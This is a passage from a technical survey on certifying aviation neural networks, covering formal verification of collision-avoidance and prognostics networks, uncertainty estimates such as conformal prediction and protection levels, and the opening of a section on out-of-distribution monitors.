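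Verifiers soon became much faster. In 2018, Wang and colleagues reported that ReluVal, which divides the inputs and tracks bounds as formulas, was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. The annual competition still includes the same 45 networks and ten properties, as 186 questions with six hours allowed for the set, or an average of 116 seconds per question. Reluplex needed nearly three hours for each proof of property 1. In earlier editions, the best tools settled nearly all of these questions within similar limits. The 2026 competition also added two sets of 50 questions derived from ACAS Xu. For these, Ladner and colleagues used a new specification language that can relate several networks, or several runs of one network, to each other.

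Ten properties cover only a small part of what a collision-avoidance system must do. Proving that a network agrees with the table everywhere is much more demanding. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier study that tried this for a slice of the problem, with the remaining time fixed at zero and both aircraft at constant speeds. The researchers divided the slice into 304,000 boxes, checked each with DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds, and passed undecided boxes to SMT solvers. The two best configurations had agreement rates of 95.4 and 95.8 per cent. That leaves thousands of boxes to cover by other means, such as hybrid designs that use parts of the original table as a safeguard for the network.

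Collins Aerospace has proposed a related method for networks with few, bounded inputs. In a talk published by MathWorks, the company divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error relative to a reference stays below a threshold throughout each region. If the proof succeeds across the whole ODD, it gives a generalisation bound that has no confidence level and does not depend on a random sample being representative of operations. It also comes closest to ruling out unintended behaviour, because the reference gives the right answer for every input, but a runway detector has no such reference.

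Verification has also found faults in other collision-avoidance networks. Cofer reports an analysis that used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to check a Boeing network trained by reinforcement learning. The network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But in one arrangement, with an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, it failed to turn away.

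### From one output to a safe flight

The properties above concern one output at a time, and checking them is called open-loop verification. A network could satisfy all ten and still cause a collision. For example, it could advise a left turn, then advise a right turn two seconds later when the geometry has changed slightly. Each turn may be reasonable by itself, but if the advice keeps alternating, the aircraft continues straight ahead.

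Closed-loop verification analyzes the aircraft and the network together over time. In an invented example, an aircraft is 0 to 40 feet above an intruder in level flight 15 seconds before they pass, and must be at least 100 feet above it when they pass. The network gives new advice every five seconds, and pilots climb at 20 to 30 feet per second.

1. With 15 seconds left, the verifier proves that "climb" is the only possible advice anywhere between 0 and 40 feet. Five seconds later the aircraft is between 100 and 190 feet above.
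2. Over that range, the verifier can only narrow the advice to "climb" or "level off". The aircraft may therefore be anywhere from 100 to 340 feet above with five seconds left.
3. The final advice may be "no action", after which the pilot could drift down at up to 10 feet per second. The lowest possible height is 50 feet, so the proof fails.

The proof may have failed because the analysis was too loose. Suppose a second analysis splits the range in step 2 and shows that "level off" is possible only above 160 feet. Any aircraft between 100 and 160 feet must then climb to at least 200, and one above 160 will still be at 160 or higher at the next step. Even after the drift, the separation is at least 110 feet, so the proof succeeds.

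The calculation depends on assumptions about the intruder's path, the climb rate and the pilot's reaction. A proof for pilots who climb at 20 feet per second does not cover a pilot who waits eight seconds before responding. These assumptions belong in the ODD or in the requirements for the rest of the system, where engineers can test them.

*ARCH-COMP22 AINNCS* (Manzanas Lopez, 2022) reports on a competition for closed-loop problems, separate from the one for single networks. Christensen and colleagues cite proofs of closed-loop avoidance properties for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, simplified open-source versions of real collision-avoidance systems. They also cite a comparison of verification methods for collision-avoidance encounters that found no tool both complete and scalable. The full systems have state spaces up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones.

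### The ForMuLA study

EASA and Collins Aerospace examined formal methods in a project called Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), which produced a report in April 2023. The use case in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* was a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance, so an error has less immediate consequences than wrong collision advice.

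The network reads a time window of condition indicators, such as measures of vibration. The competition's version of the problem, which Collins also supplied, has three convolutional networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes three kinds of property:

- Robustness. Small disturbances in the readings must change the estimate only slightly.
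- Monotonicity. The estimate must respond in the right direction when an indicator shifts steadily by 5 to 20 per cent. For example, growing vibration should not lengthen a bearing's predicted life.
- If-then. When the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must fall in an expected range.

Monotonicity is the most useful of the three to engineers, because it expresses a physical expectation and does not require knowing the correct remaining life.

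*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) describes how Collins checked a network of this kind. The researchers wrote stability and monotonicity as linear constraints and applied an existing verifier. To make the analysis faster and more complete, they combined abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for counterexamples. They could not verify the full requirement, which covers every possible bearing history, so they checked the properties around each point in the test set. Success at those points does not prove the requirement for histories between them. The researchers left to future work both the evidence that test points can stand in for all histories and a bound on the resulting error.

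EASA concluded that the demonstrations provided concrete evidence that formal methods can help to assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. In its summary, the agency recommends no particular method or tool. The team used statistical methods, not formal proof, for data quality. Stefani and colleagues criticise one such check, which compared mission patterns with operating environments by visual inspection instead of a numerical measure.

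In the W-shaped process, formal verification belongs mainly in the verification of the trained model, where it supplements tests on held-out data. Engineers can repeat it after converting the trained model into the inference model. Conventional software has a precedent in DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, published in 2011.

Cofer suggests that simple networks, those with a small number of bounded sensor inputs and excluding image networks, could eventually support functions up to DAL A. The applicant would use formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing to show that the network has no unintended behaviour. Reaching DAL A is a reasonable ambition for a network with a complete reference, but it goes well beyond EASA's present limit of DAL C.

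### Image networks

Vision raises the number of inputs from five to hundreds of thousands. The competition's sets of questions show the difference in size.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Time allowed for the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 5 | 186 | 6 hours |
| Classifiers for small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 5.6 hours |
| Collins Aerospace image network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 6 hours |
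| VGG-16, an older large image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 6 hours |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The Collins network has fewer parameters than the CIFAR-100 classifiers, but its input is large enough for a 640 by 640 pixel colour image, and each verification query has a one-hour time limit. Fewer than half of the participants voted to include it in the main part of the competition. A runway detector that works on full camera frames would be more like this network than like the small classifiers.

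Researchers have obtained aviation results on easier problems. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher et al., 2024) verifies an image classifier under development at Airbus against noise and changes in brightness and contrast. The classifier was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. A network that is robust to a large change in brightness is also robust to a smaller one in the same range, and the team used this to avoid nearly 60 per cent of the verifier runs.

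In 2021, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues verified a closed loop that includes a camera. In their system, a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft using images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. They trained a second network to generate such images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers for other variation, and connected it to the first so that the verifier had to search only a handful of inputs. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre for every image the generator can produce. The proof does not cover real images outside that set, so they measured how much of the real data the generator could reproduce.

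### Objections to formal proof

A proof establishes only the property that engineers specify, and that property may leave out something important. For example, they can prove that a network turns right for an intruder on the left without considering a second intruder. Requirements for images are even harder to write. Some tools can suggest properties. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat describes NASA's Prophecy, which infers conditions under which a network gives a certain output and then proves them. But such a property describes what the network does, and an engineer still has to decide whether the network should do it. This problem is least serious for collision avoidance, where the lookup table gives the right answer throughout the domain.

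The stated input range can also be too wide. A box with separate limits for each sensor includes combinations that cannot occur, and engineers may waste time on counterexamples found there. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu proposes enclosing the operational design domain (ODD) more tightly in a convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that contains a set of points. Current verifiers can handle this shape directly. The hull excludes many impossible combinations but may keep some, since the region covered by real data can have hollows.

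Changing each pixel slightly does not represent fog or glare. Glare might brighten 50,000 neighbouring pixels by 100 levels, far outside a box that allows two levels each, while the box contains speckled noise that no camera produces. Verifiers can examine a more realistic disturbance if engineers express it with a few parameters. For a uniform haze of strength t, each pixel becomes

x(t) = (1 − t)x₀ + tc,

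where c is the colour of the haze. The verifier then considers every t from 0 to 0.3, for example, instead of changing pixels separately. Real fog thickens with distance, so this formula would also need the distance to each part of the scene. A generator network can represent more complex changes, as in the taxiing study, but then the proof is limited by the quality of the generator.

Scale is the most persistent problem. Christensen and colleagues note that the computation Reluplex requires grows exponentially with the size of the network, and better bounds delay this growth but do not eliminate it. Some competition tools also offer statistical guarantees for networks too large to verify. These may be useful, but they depend on sampling assumptions that a proof would avoid. Developers can also choose a smaller network, or train one so that its bounds stay tight, if they accept some loss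 of accuracy. For a large detector, formal methods will probably remain limited to checking selected images and disturbances.

Even a correct proof may not hold on the aircraft's computer, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round after each operation. If two scores differ by 0.00001, rounding may reverse their order. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a margin. For example, if the higher score is proven to lead by at least 0.001, and rounding can change the difference by no more than 0.0001, the order cannot change. Some tools, including PyRAT, account for rounding in their bounds when they run on an ordinary processor. The result must still hold after the model is converted to airborne code.

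Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both would be counted as correct. Ladner and colleagues therefore had to revise the rules, and the 2026 edition required counterexamples to satisfy the input limits exactly. If a counterexample's output met the conditions only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool kept its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof.

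Verifiers contain bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a false proof looks the same as a true one. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one, and it includes questions designed to expose unsound tools. The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, was written with an AI coding assistant in two months. Its result shows that it solves many problems quickly, but a certification authority would need separate evidence before accepting its proofs. Applicants could run two independently developed verifiers, or use one that records its proofs in a form that a simpler program can check.

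### Maturity by size and type of network

Formal methods as a class are at step 3 because EASA has stated in a publication that they can be applied to several of its learning-assurance objectives. Individual applications rank lower.

| Application | Typical size | What researchers have tried to prove | Maturity step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, single outputs | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Properties over whole regions of the ODD | 2 |
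| Collision avoidance, closed loop | Simplified systems | Separation under stated assumptions about both aircraft | 2 |
| Remaining life of bearings | 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, 400 to 800 inputs | Stability and monotonicity around test points | 2 |
| Taxiing from small images | 128 pixels in the closed-loop study | Safe steering for all images from a generator | 2 |
| General image classifiers | 2.5 to 138 million parameters | Robustness around individual images | 1 |

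## Uncertainty estimates

An uncertainty estimate attaches a probability or a range to each output of a model. For a runway detector, the estimate might be that a marked corner is within 3 pixels of its true position, with 95 per cent probability. A test result gives the detector's average error rate, and a formal proof covers at most a few selected images, so neither indicates how far to trust the corners that the detector has just marked.

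Navigation software needs an uncertainty estimate from each source of position because it combines the sources and weights each by its stated accuracy. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes an Airbus landing system that works this way. Suppose satellite navigation has a standard deviation σ (the typical size of its error) of 10 metres, and the camera system reports a σ of 5 metres. The weights are usually proportional to 1/σ², so the camera gets 80 per cent of the weight. If fog has put the camera's estimate 50 metres off and the satellite position is exact, the combined position is 40 metres off. If the camera system had reported a σ of 50 metres, it would have received less than 4 per cent of the weight, and the combined position would be about 2 metres off.

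### Noise and ignorance

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, a runway corner seen from three nautical miles away is smaller than a pixel, and two careful people will label it in slightly different places. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in what the model has learned, for example because its training images included no snow-covered runways. More training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, so in principle developers can use the distinction to decide whether to collect more images or buy a better camera.

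The division is disputed, partly because what counts as noise depends on the equipment. When haze hides the runway threshold from an ordinary camera, the uncertainty is irreducible for that camera, but an infrared camera might see through the haze. Some errors also fit neither kind. Delseny and colleagues list three learning errors, one of which arises when the chosen family of models contains nothing close to the intended function. That error does not come from noise in the data, and more data would not remove it.

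In practice, developers observe only the total error. Klushyn and colleagues train their system on the detector's actual errors, which come from both ambiguous labels and imperfect training, and do not try to separate the two sources. Only the total matters for navigation, but the estimate holds only for images like those on which they measured the errors.

### Calibrated on average, wrong in fog

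A detector is calibrated if 90 per cent of the outputs to which it assigns 90 per cent confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. When a model outputs ranges, 95 per cent of its "95 per cent" ranges must contain the true value. The hypothetical detector below assigns a confidence of 97 per cent to every image.

| Weather | Images | Stated confidence | Correct outputs | Observed accuracy |
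|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,700 | 97% | 9,603 | 99% |
| Fog | 300 | 97% | 97 | 32% |
| All | 10,000 | 97% | 9,700 | 97% |

This detector is perfectly calibrated over all 10,000 images, but in fog it is wrong two times out of three. Engineers would find the problem by checking foggy images separately, if someone had listed fog as a condition and collected enough examples.

To be useful, an uncertainty estimate must be sharp as well as calibrated. A sharp estimate gives a range as narrow as the evidence allows. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who states the yearly average chance of rain every day. These forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic because they are the same every day.

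### Estimates from a single run

The cheapest estimate is the percentage that a classifier already produces. Its last layer gives each class a raw score zᵢ, and a function called softmax converts the scores to percentages:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Modern networks tend to be overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing a network's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to confidences. T is normally 1, and developers instead choose the value that best fits a separate set of images. With raw scores of 6 for "runway" and 2 for "taxiway", the stated confidence in "runway" is 98 per cent at T = 1 and 88 per cent at T = 2. On board, the method adds one division per class.

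A single temperature adjusts the scores for clear and foggy images by the same rule, so it cannot correct the detector in the table. Softmax also divides 100 per cent among the listed classes, even when the image belongs to none of them, such as a picture of a car park. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) warn that the confidence scores of runway detectors are often too high or too low and carry no statistical guarantee. These scores also cover only the presence of a runway, not the position of its corners.

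For positions, a network can predict a standard deviation σ along with each coordinate. If r is the error in that coordinate, training minimises

r²/(2σ²) + ln σ.

For an error of 4 pixels, this loss is 8 if the network predicted σ = 1, about 1.9 if it predicted σ = 4, and 2.8 if it predicted σ = 16. Training therefore penalises both underestimating and overestimating the uncertainty.

Valentin and colleagues trained such networks on cropped LARD images that already contained the whole runway. The mean error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, and the typical σ was about 1 pixel. The networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. The estimates were close to calibrated, but σ had to be about 20 per cent larger to match the errors. A possible cause is the loss in their paper, which has 2 ln σ where the standard formula has ln σ. Training with this loss would make every σ about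 29 per cent too small. They split the images at random, so the validation images probably show the same runways as the training images, and calibration at a new airport could be worse.

Klushyn and colleagues add an uncertainty estimate to a trained detector. They freeze the detector and attach extra layers that predict how far each corner may be off, in which direction, and how the horizontal and vertical errors are related. They then calibrate the result with a temperature parameter. The detector's own outputs don't change, which could save an applicant from verifying them again. On a data-centre graphics processor, the time per image rose by about 16 per cent, from 20.7 to 23.9 milliseconds.

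On Airbus's internal landing images, the uncertainty estimates were well calibrated for the corners. They were less well calibrated for the aircraft's position because the conversion from pixels to metres assumes that small errors have proportional effects, which is inaccurate when the runway is far away. The conversion also treats the camera's position and optics as exactly known. In fog at Charlotte, which was unlike the training data, the detector failed in several frames, and the predicted spread did not consistently grow.

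Evidential networks try to express ignorance in a single run. In the version that Sensoy and colleagues proposed in 2018, the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of K classes. Then

S = Σ(eₖ + 1), pₖ = (eₖ + 1)/S, ignorance = K/S.

With three classes and 27 units of evidence for "runway", S is 30, the probability of "runway" is 93 per cent and the ignorance is 0.1. With no evidence, each class gets a probability of one third and the ignorance is 1. The method adds almost no computation, but training labels record only the correct class, not how much evidence an image should provide. In 2022 Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued that minimising this kind of loss does not reward accurate estimates of ignorance. The estimate then depends largely on settings the developer chooses, so an applicant would struggle to justify it to an authority.

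### Estimates from many runs

Bayesian methods treat the weights as uncertain. Engineers start with a probability distribution over possible sets of weights, update it with the training data, and average the predictions from all the sets that remain plausible. Exact averaging is infeasible for models with millions of weights, so practical methods average over a small sample of sets.

Monte Carlo dropout is the most common shortcut. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. If the network keeps doing this in operation, each run gives a slightly different answer, and the spread of the answers serves as the uncertainty estimate. Sixteen runs of the Airbus detector, one after another, would take about 330 milliseconds. Klushyn and colleagues' batch timings suggest that the same processor could do them together in about 71 milliseconds, which is still too slow for 30 images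 a second. An aircraft computer would probably have less spare capacity. The random choices also make a test hard to repeat, unless developers store a fixed list of the neurons to switch off.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with different random starting weights. If network m predicts a position μₘ with standard deviation σₘ, the combined variance is

average of σₘ² + variance of the μₘ.

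Suppose five networks place a corner at pixels 409, 410, 411, 412 and 413, each with σ = 2. The average variance is 4 and the variance between the five positions adds 2, so the combined σ is 2.4 pixels. In fog, the networks might place the corner at 370, 380, 405, 440 and 460 and still each output σ = 2. The variance between positions now adds 1,184, so the combined σ is 34 pixels, where a single network would have given 2. Using five networks takes five times the memory and computation of using one.

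Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained on the same airports can learn the same shortcut, such as relying on the green grass. Zouzou and colleagues compared two different detectors trained on the same runway images and found no clear correlation between their accuracies on individual images. This is mildly encouraging, but both detectors' predictions overlapped the true runway well in nearly every image, so the comparison mostly covers small errors.

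*Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation* (Javanmardi and Hüllermeier, 2022) notes that Bayesian methods are vulnerable to a wrongly specified model, and that ensembles are simple but their outputs are hard to interpret as probabilities. Neither method guarantees that a stated 99 per cent range will contain the true value 99 per cent of the time.

### Conformal prediction

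Conformal prediction does provide such a guarantee, and it works with any trained model. The basic version has four steps.

1. Engineers set aside n calibration samples that played no part in training, and choose a permitted error rate α.
2. They run the model on each sample and record a score, usually the size of the error, |y − ŷ|.
3. They sort the scores and find q, the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
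4. For each new input, the system reports the range from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

With 999 samples and a 1 per cent error target, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99, so q is the 990th smallest score. If the new sample comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 990 is 99 per cent, or slightly more if there are ties. This guarantee holds for any distribution of errors and any quality of model, although a poor model gets wide ranges.

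The 99 per cent coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. One set of 999 samples may happen to contain few large errors and give a range that is too narrow. For nine in ten such sets, the true coverage lies between about 98.4 and 99.5 per cent.

A target error rate of 1 in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 samples. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, and only an infinite range has the guarantee. With exactly 99,999, q is the largest error in the set, so a single mislabelled image could determine it. There is also a 37 per cent chance that the true error rate is above the target. To exclude that with 95 per cent confidence, the team would need about 300,000 samples, the same number as the 3/n rule gives for testing.

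The basic range has the same width for every input, which makes little sense when the runway may be 300 metres or 5 kilometres away. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier describe two ways to vary the width. Engineers can divide each error by a predicted difficulty σ(x), such as the standard deviations above, and report ŷ ± qσ(x). Alternatively, they can train one model to predict a low value and another to predict a high value, then use the calibration samples to widen or narrow the range between them. In flight, conformal prediction adds only a few arithmetic operations to the underlying model.

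### What exchangeability demands

The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. If the 999 calibration scores and the new score were shuffled together, nobody could tell from their values which one was new. Independent random draws from one population are exchangeable.

Video frames from the same landing are not independent, because they resemble one another. Engineers can instead take one score from each landing, such as its largest error, but they then need 999 landings.

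An approach to an unfamiliar runway breaks the assumption more severely. Suppose the calibration images come from airports that an airline already serves, and q is 6 pixels. The airline then adds a desert airport with faded markings, where only 60 per cent of the errors are within 6 pixels. The system still reports "within 6 pixels, 99 per cent". The algorithm does not detect the change, so a separate monitor is needed to reject unfamiliar inputs.

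Engineers could cover new airports by treating each airport as one sample, if they chose the calibration airports at random from all those that might be added. With the 260 airports in LARD 2.0, the lowest error rate they could target would be 1 in 261.

Javanmardi and Hüllermeier also describe a weighted version that gives more weight to calibration samples that resemble the new input. They say it is valid without exchangeability, but its guarantee weakens as the samples differ more from the new input. Engineers would have to know how much the new airport differs from the calibration data before anyone had flown there.

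Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee does not apply to each condition separately. If fog makes up 3 per cent of approaches, coverage can average 99 per cent while being 99.9 per cent in clear air and 70 per cent in fog. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023), which applies the method to vehicles that might stray onto a runway during a landing, states that it cannot give a confidence range conditional on a particular input. Engineers can calibrate separately for fog, using 999 foggy samples, but they can do this only for conditions they have identified.

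### Runway boxes

A vision system often crops the runway out of the full image before looking for its corners, so the box around the runway must contain all of it. Zouzou and colleagues used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes from two detectors in YOLO, a widely used family of fast image networks, on LARD's mixed synthetic and real test images. They aimed for boxes that contain the whole runway at least 70 per cent of the time. Any of a box's four sides can cut off part of the runway, so they allowed each side an error rate of 7.5 per cent, which keeps the combined error rate to at most 30 per cent.

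| Detector and margin | Coverage achieved | Average margin per side |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed number of pixels | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5, share of box size | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6, fixed number of pixels | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6, share of box size | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

Coverage exceeded the target because dividing the error rate among the sides of the box is conservative when one bad box misses on several sides at once. Enlarging the boxes raised the detectors' scores from about 1 to between 53 and 57 on a 100-point metric that counts a detection only if the box contains the whole runway. The original detectors had scored almost perfectly on the usual metric, which accepts boxes that cut off a corner of the runway.

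Still, about a quarter of the enlarged boxes cut off part of the runway. A stricter target would require more data and produce larger boxes. Using all 2,315 test images for calibration would have allowed a target no stricter than about 1 in 580 for a four-sided box. The coverage figures apply only to runways the detector found, since a missed runway has no box to enlarge.

### Remaining life of engines

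Engine-life prediction can tolerate more error than landing can. Most studies use C-MAPSS, a set of simulated turbofan records from NASA. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier applied conformal prediction to two kinds of model on these data. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) trains a network to predict its own variance. On the four C-MAPSS data sets, the network's 95 per cent ranges contained the true remaining life in 93.5 to 95.2 per cent of cases.

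That is good calibration at the 95 per cent level. The paper also reports deviations of up to 7 percentage points across the 90, 95 and 99 per cent levels, so the largest must have occurred at 90 or 99. At 99 per cent, a shortfall of 7 points would mean that 8 per cent of true values fall outside the range, instead of the stated 1 per cent. The paper claims that calibrated ranges were previously unavailable for these data, which overlooks the conformal study from three years earlier.

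The data here may also violate exchangeability. Each engine supplies many overlapping stretches of sensor data, which, like video frames, are not independent. The training records run until the engine fails, whereas the test records can stop at any earlier point, so the two sets may contain different mixes of new and worn engines.

A two-sided range also uses part of its error allowance on engines that last longer than predicted. Those engines cost money, but one that fails early may endanger a flight. Engineers can instead use the signed error ŷ − y as the conformal score and report only a lower limit. If the model predicts 80 flights and q is 25, the planner receives "at least 55 flights, with 99 per cent probability" and schedules the inspection before then.

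### Position bounds modelled on satellite navigation

Aviation already has a strict way to express how far a position can be trusted. A satellite receiver computes a protection level, a bound on its position error that holds with a specified probability even if one of its measurements contains an undetected fault. If this bound exceeds the alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate, the receiver signals that it is unavailable, and the crew uses another source. The danger is an error beyond the alert limit with no warning. The International Civil Aviation Organization's standard for satellite-guided Category I approaches allows this in about 2 of 10 million approaches.

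*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the calculation to runway corners. Four corners give eight pixel coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns. The two extra measurements allow a consistency check, because four wrongly placed corners seldom match the runway's known shape from any viewpoint.

1. Engineers set a risk budget, here 1 in 100,000, and give half to ordinary noise and half to undetected faults.
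2. For ordinary noise, they multiply the standard deviation σ of each position coordinate by a factor k. A normal distribution and half the budget make k about 4.6.
3. For each corner, they find the direction of error that moves the position most while disturbing the consistency check least. The ratio of these two effects is the slope g.
4. They calculate λ, the largest disturbance that the check may miss. If each corner is faulty in 1 image out of 10,000, there is a fault in about 4 out of 10,000, and the other half of the budget lets the check miss 1.25 per cent of them.
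5. The protection level is the largest g, multiplied by λ, plus kσ.

Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with random errors of 1 pixel in each coordinate. The table shows the bound on the distance along the approach.

| Distance from runway | Points located | Orientation | Protection level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | Estimated from the image | Over 700 m |
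| 2 km | 4 | Supplied by other sensors | Under 140 m |
| 1 km | 4 | Estimated from the image | Over 400 m |
| 1 km | 20 | Estimated from the image | About 32 m |
| 1 km | 30 | Estimated from the image | Under 26 m |

Distance is hard to judge from a head-on view, and a small change in pitch looks much like a small change in distance. At 2 kilometres, with the aircraft little more than 100 metres above the ground, the sideways and vertical bounds were between 24 and 52 metres. When the orientation was known, they fell to about 2.5 and 6 metres. The bounds are proportional to the pixel error, so a detector twice as precise would halve them. The results suggest that a landing system should take its orientation from other sensors and locate many more points than the four corners.

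The simulation did not include a neural network. The assumed fault rate is the weakest part of the argument, because satellite operators have years of records of faulty signals, but Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has such records for runway corners. If each corner were faulty in 1 image out of 500, two would be faulty together in about 2.4 of every 100,000 images. Four corners are too few to protect against double faults, so these faults alone would exceed the whole budget and no protection level would exist.

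That calculation still assumes that corners fail independently. Valentin and colleagues tested the consistency check by moving the far end of the runway by 184 metres in every image, and it clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones. But they point out that the check weakens as errors become more correlated and cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. For example, if the detector marks a parallel taxiway of similar shape, all four corners are consistent with an aircraft further to one side. Choosing a larger σ to be cautious doesn't help detect such faults, and it lets more of the other faults pass.

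### What the integrity demand requires

An integrity requirement demands that the error almost never exceed a set bound without warning. Calibration studies measure much more frequent errors. Klushyn and colleagues typically check coverage levels only from 1 to 99 per cent, because too few samples fall at the extremes. A detector could pass that test and still make large errors a hundred times as often as an integrity budget of 1 in 100,000 allows.

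Protection levels for small probabilities depend on an assumed error distribution. Tightening the budget from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 10 million raises k by less than a fifth, but only if the errors still follow a normal distribution that far into the tails. Klushyn and colleagues found that a heavier-tailed distribution better fitted the errors of such detectors on general photographs of people, but they kept the normal distribution for landing because the navigation software requires it.

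Conformal prediction avoids that assumption but needs more data. The same tightening raises the minimum number of calibration samples from 99,999 to 4,999,999, and each sample must come from a separate approach if the requirement is per approach. The guarantee is also an average over all conditions, whereas a crew landing in fog needs the bound to hold in fog. Conformal ranges are therefore reasonable evidence for a 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent error target in familiar conditions. For anything close to the integrity requirement, an applicant needs independent measurements, such as satellite or radio-altimeter data, that do not fail for the same reasons as the camera.

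### Maturity and computing cost

EASA sets objectives for confidence estimates but does not choose a method, so uncertainty estimation as a class is at step 3. The MLEAP consortium recommended conformal prediction, but that does not count towards step 3 because the recommendation was not EASA's own.

| Method | Extra computing in flight | Maturity step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw softmax and detection scores | None | 2 | Runway detectors, without a guarantee |
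| Temperature-scaled softmax | Almost none | 1 | General image recognition |
| Predicted variance | About 16% in the Airbus system | 2 | Runway corners and engine life |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run per sample, often 10 or more | 1 | General image recognition |
| Deep ensembles | One run and one set of weights per network | 1 | Robot vision |
| Evidential networks | Almost none | 1 | General image recognition |
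| Conformal prediction | Almost none | 2 | Runway boxes and engine life |
| Protection levels for vision | Small matrix calculations | 2 | Simulated runway approaches |

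## Out-of-distribution detection, runtime monitors and fallback designs

An uncertainty estimate does not show when a new image is unlike the images used to calibrate the estimate. A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks the model's inputs or outputs during operation and can reject them. Many monitors look for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the model's training and test data. Cima and colleagues consider this check a prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data.

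### Outside the domain, unfamiliar or wrong

An image can fall outside the operational design domain (ODD), differ from the training data, or lead the detector to a wrong answer. Any one of these can happen without the other two.

| Approach | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Output correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 4°, just above the ODD's limit of 3.8°, with a detector whose training extended slightly beyond the ODD | No | Yes | Yes |
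| To a newly resurfaced runway without tyre marks, in clear daylight | Yes | No | Yes |
| To an airport in the training set, in clear daylight, but the detector marks a parallel taxiway | Yes | Yes | No |

Each case needs its own check. Conventional software can compare the glide-path angle with the ODD's limits without using the image. Recognising that the resurfaced runway is unfamiliar requires comparing its image with the training images. Neither check would help in the taxiway case, but the system could catch that error by comparing the detector's output with the aircraft's position from satellite navigation.

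An OOD alarm is therefore different from an error alarm. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, a 2020 study of Boeing's experimental taxiing network TaxiNet, reports that adding a tyre mark to simulated runway images had a negligible effect on the network. A sensitive OOD detector might have rejected those images anyway.

Monitors can also check assumptions unrelated to images. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose calculating during operation how likely the design-time assumptions are to still hold, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. Such a monitor could check that the pilot is climbing as fast as a collision-avoidance proof assumed.

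### How the detectors work

The OOD detector that needs the least computation rejects an image when the model's own confidence falls below a threshold. This adds almost no processing, but in the Airbus test in fog at Charlotte, the predicted uncertainty did not consistently increase even as the runway detector failed.

Other detectors measure distance in feature space. A late layer of the network reduces each image to a list of numbers, called features. Engineers calculate the mean μ of the training images' features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new image with features z, the Mahalanobis distance D is given by

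D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

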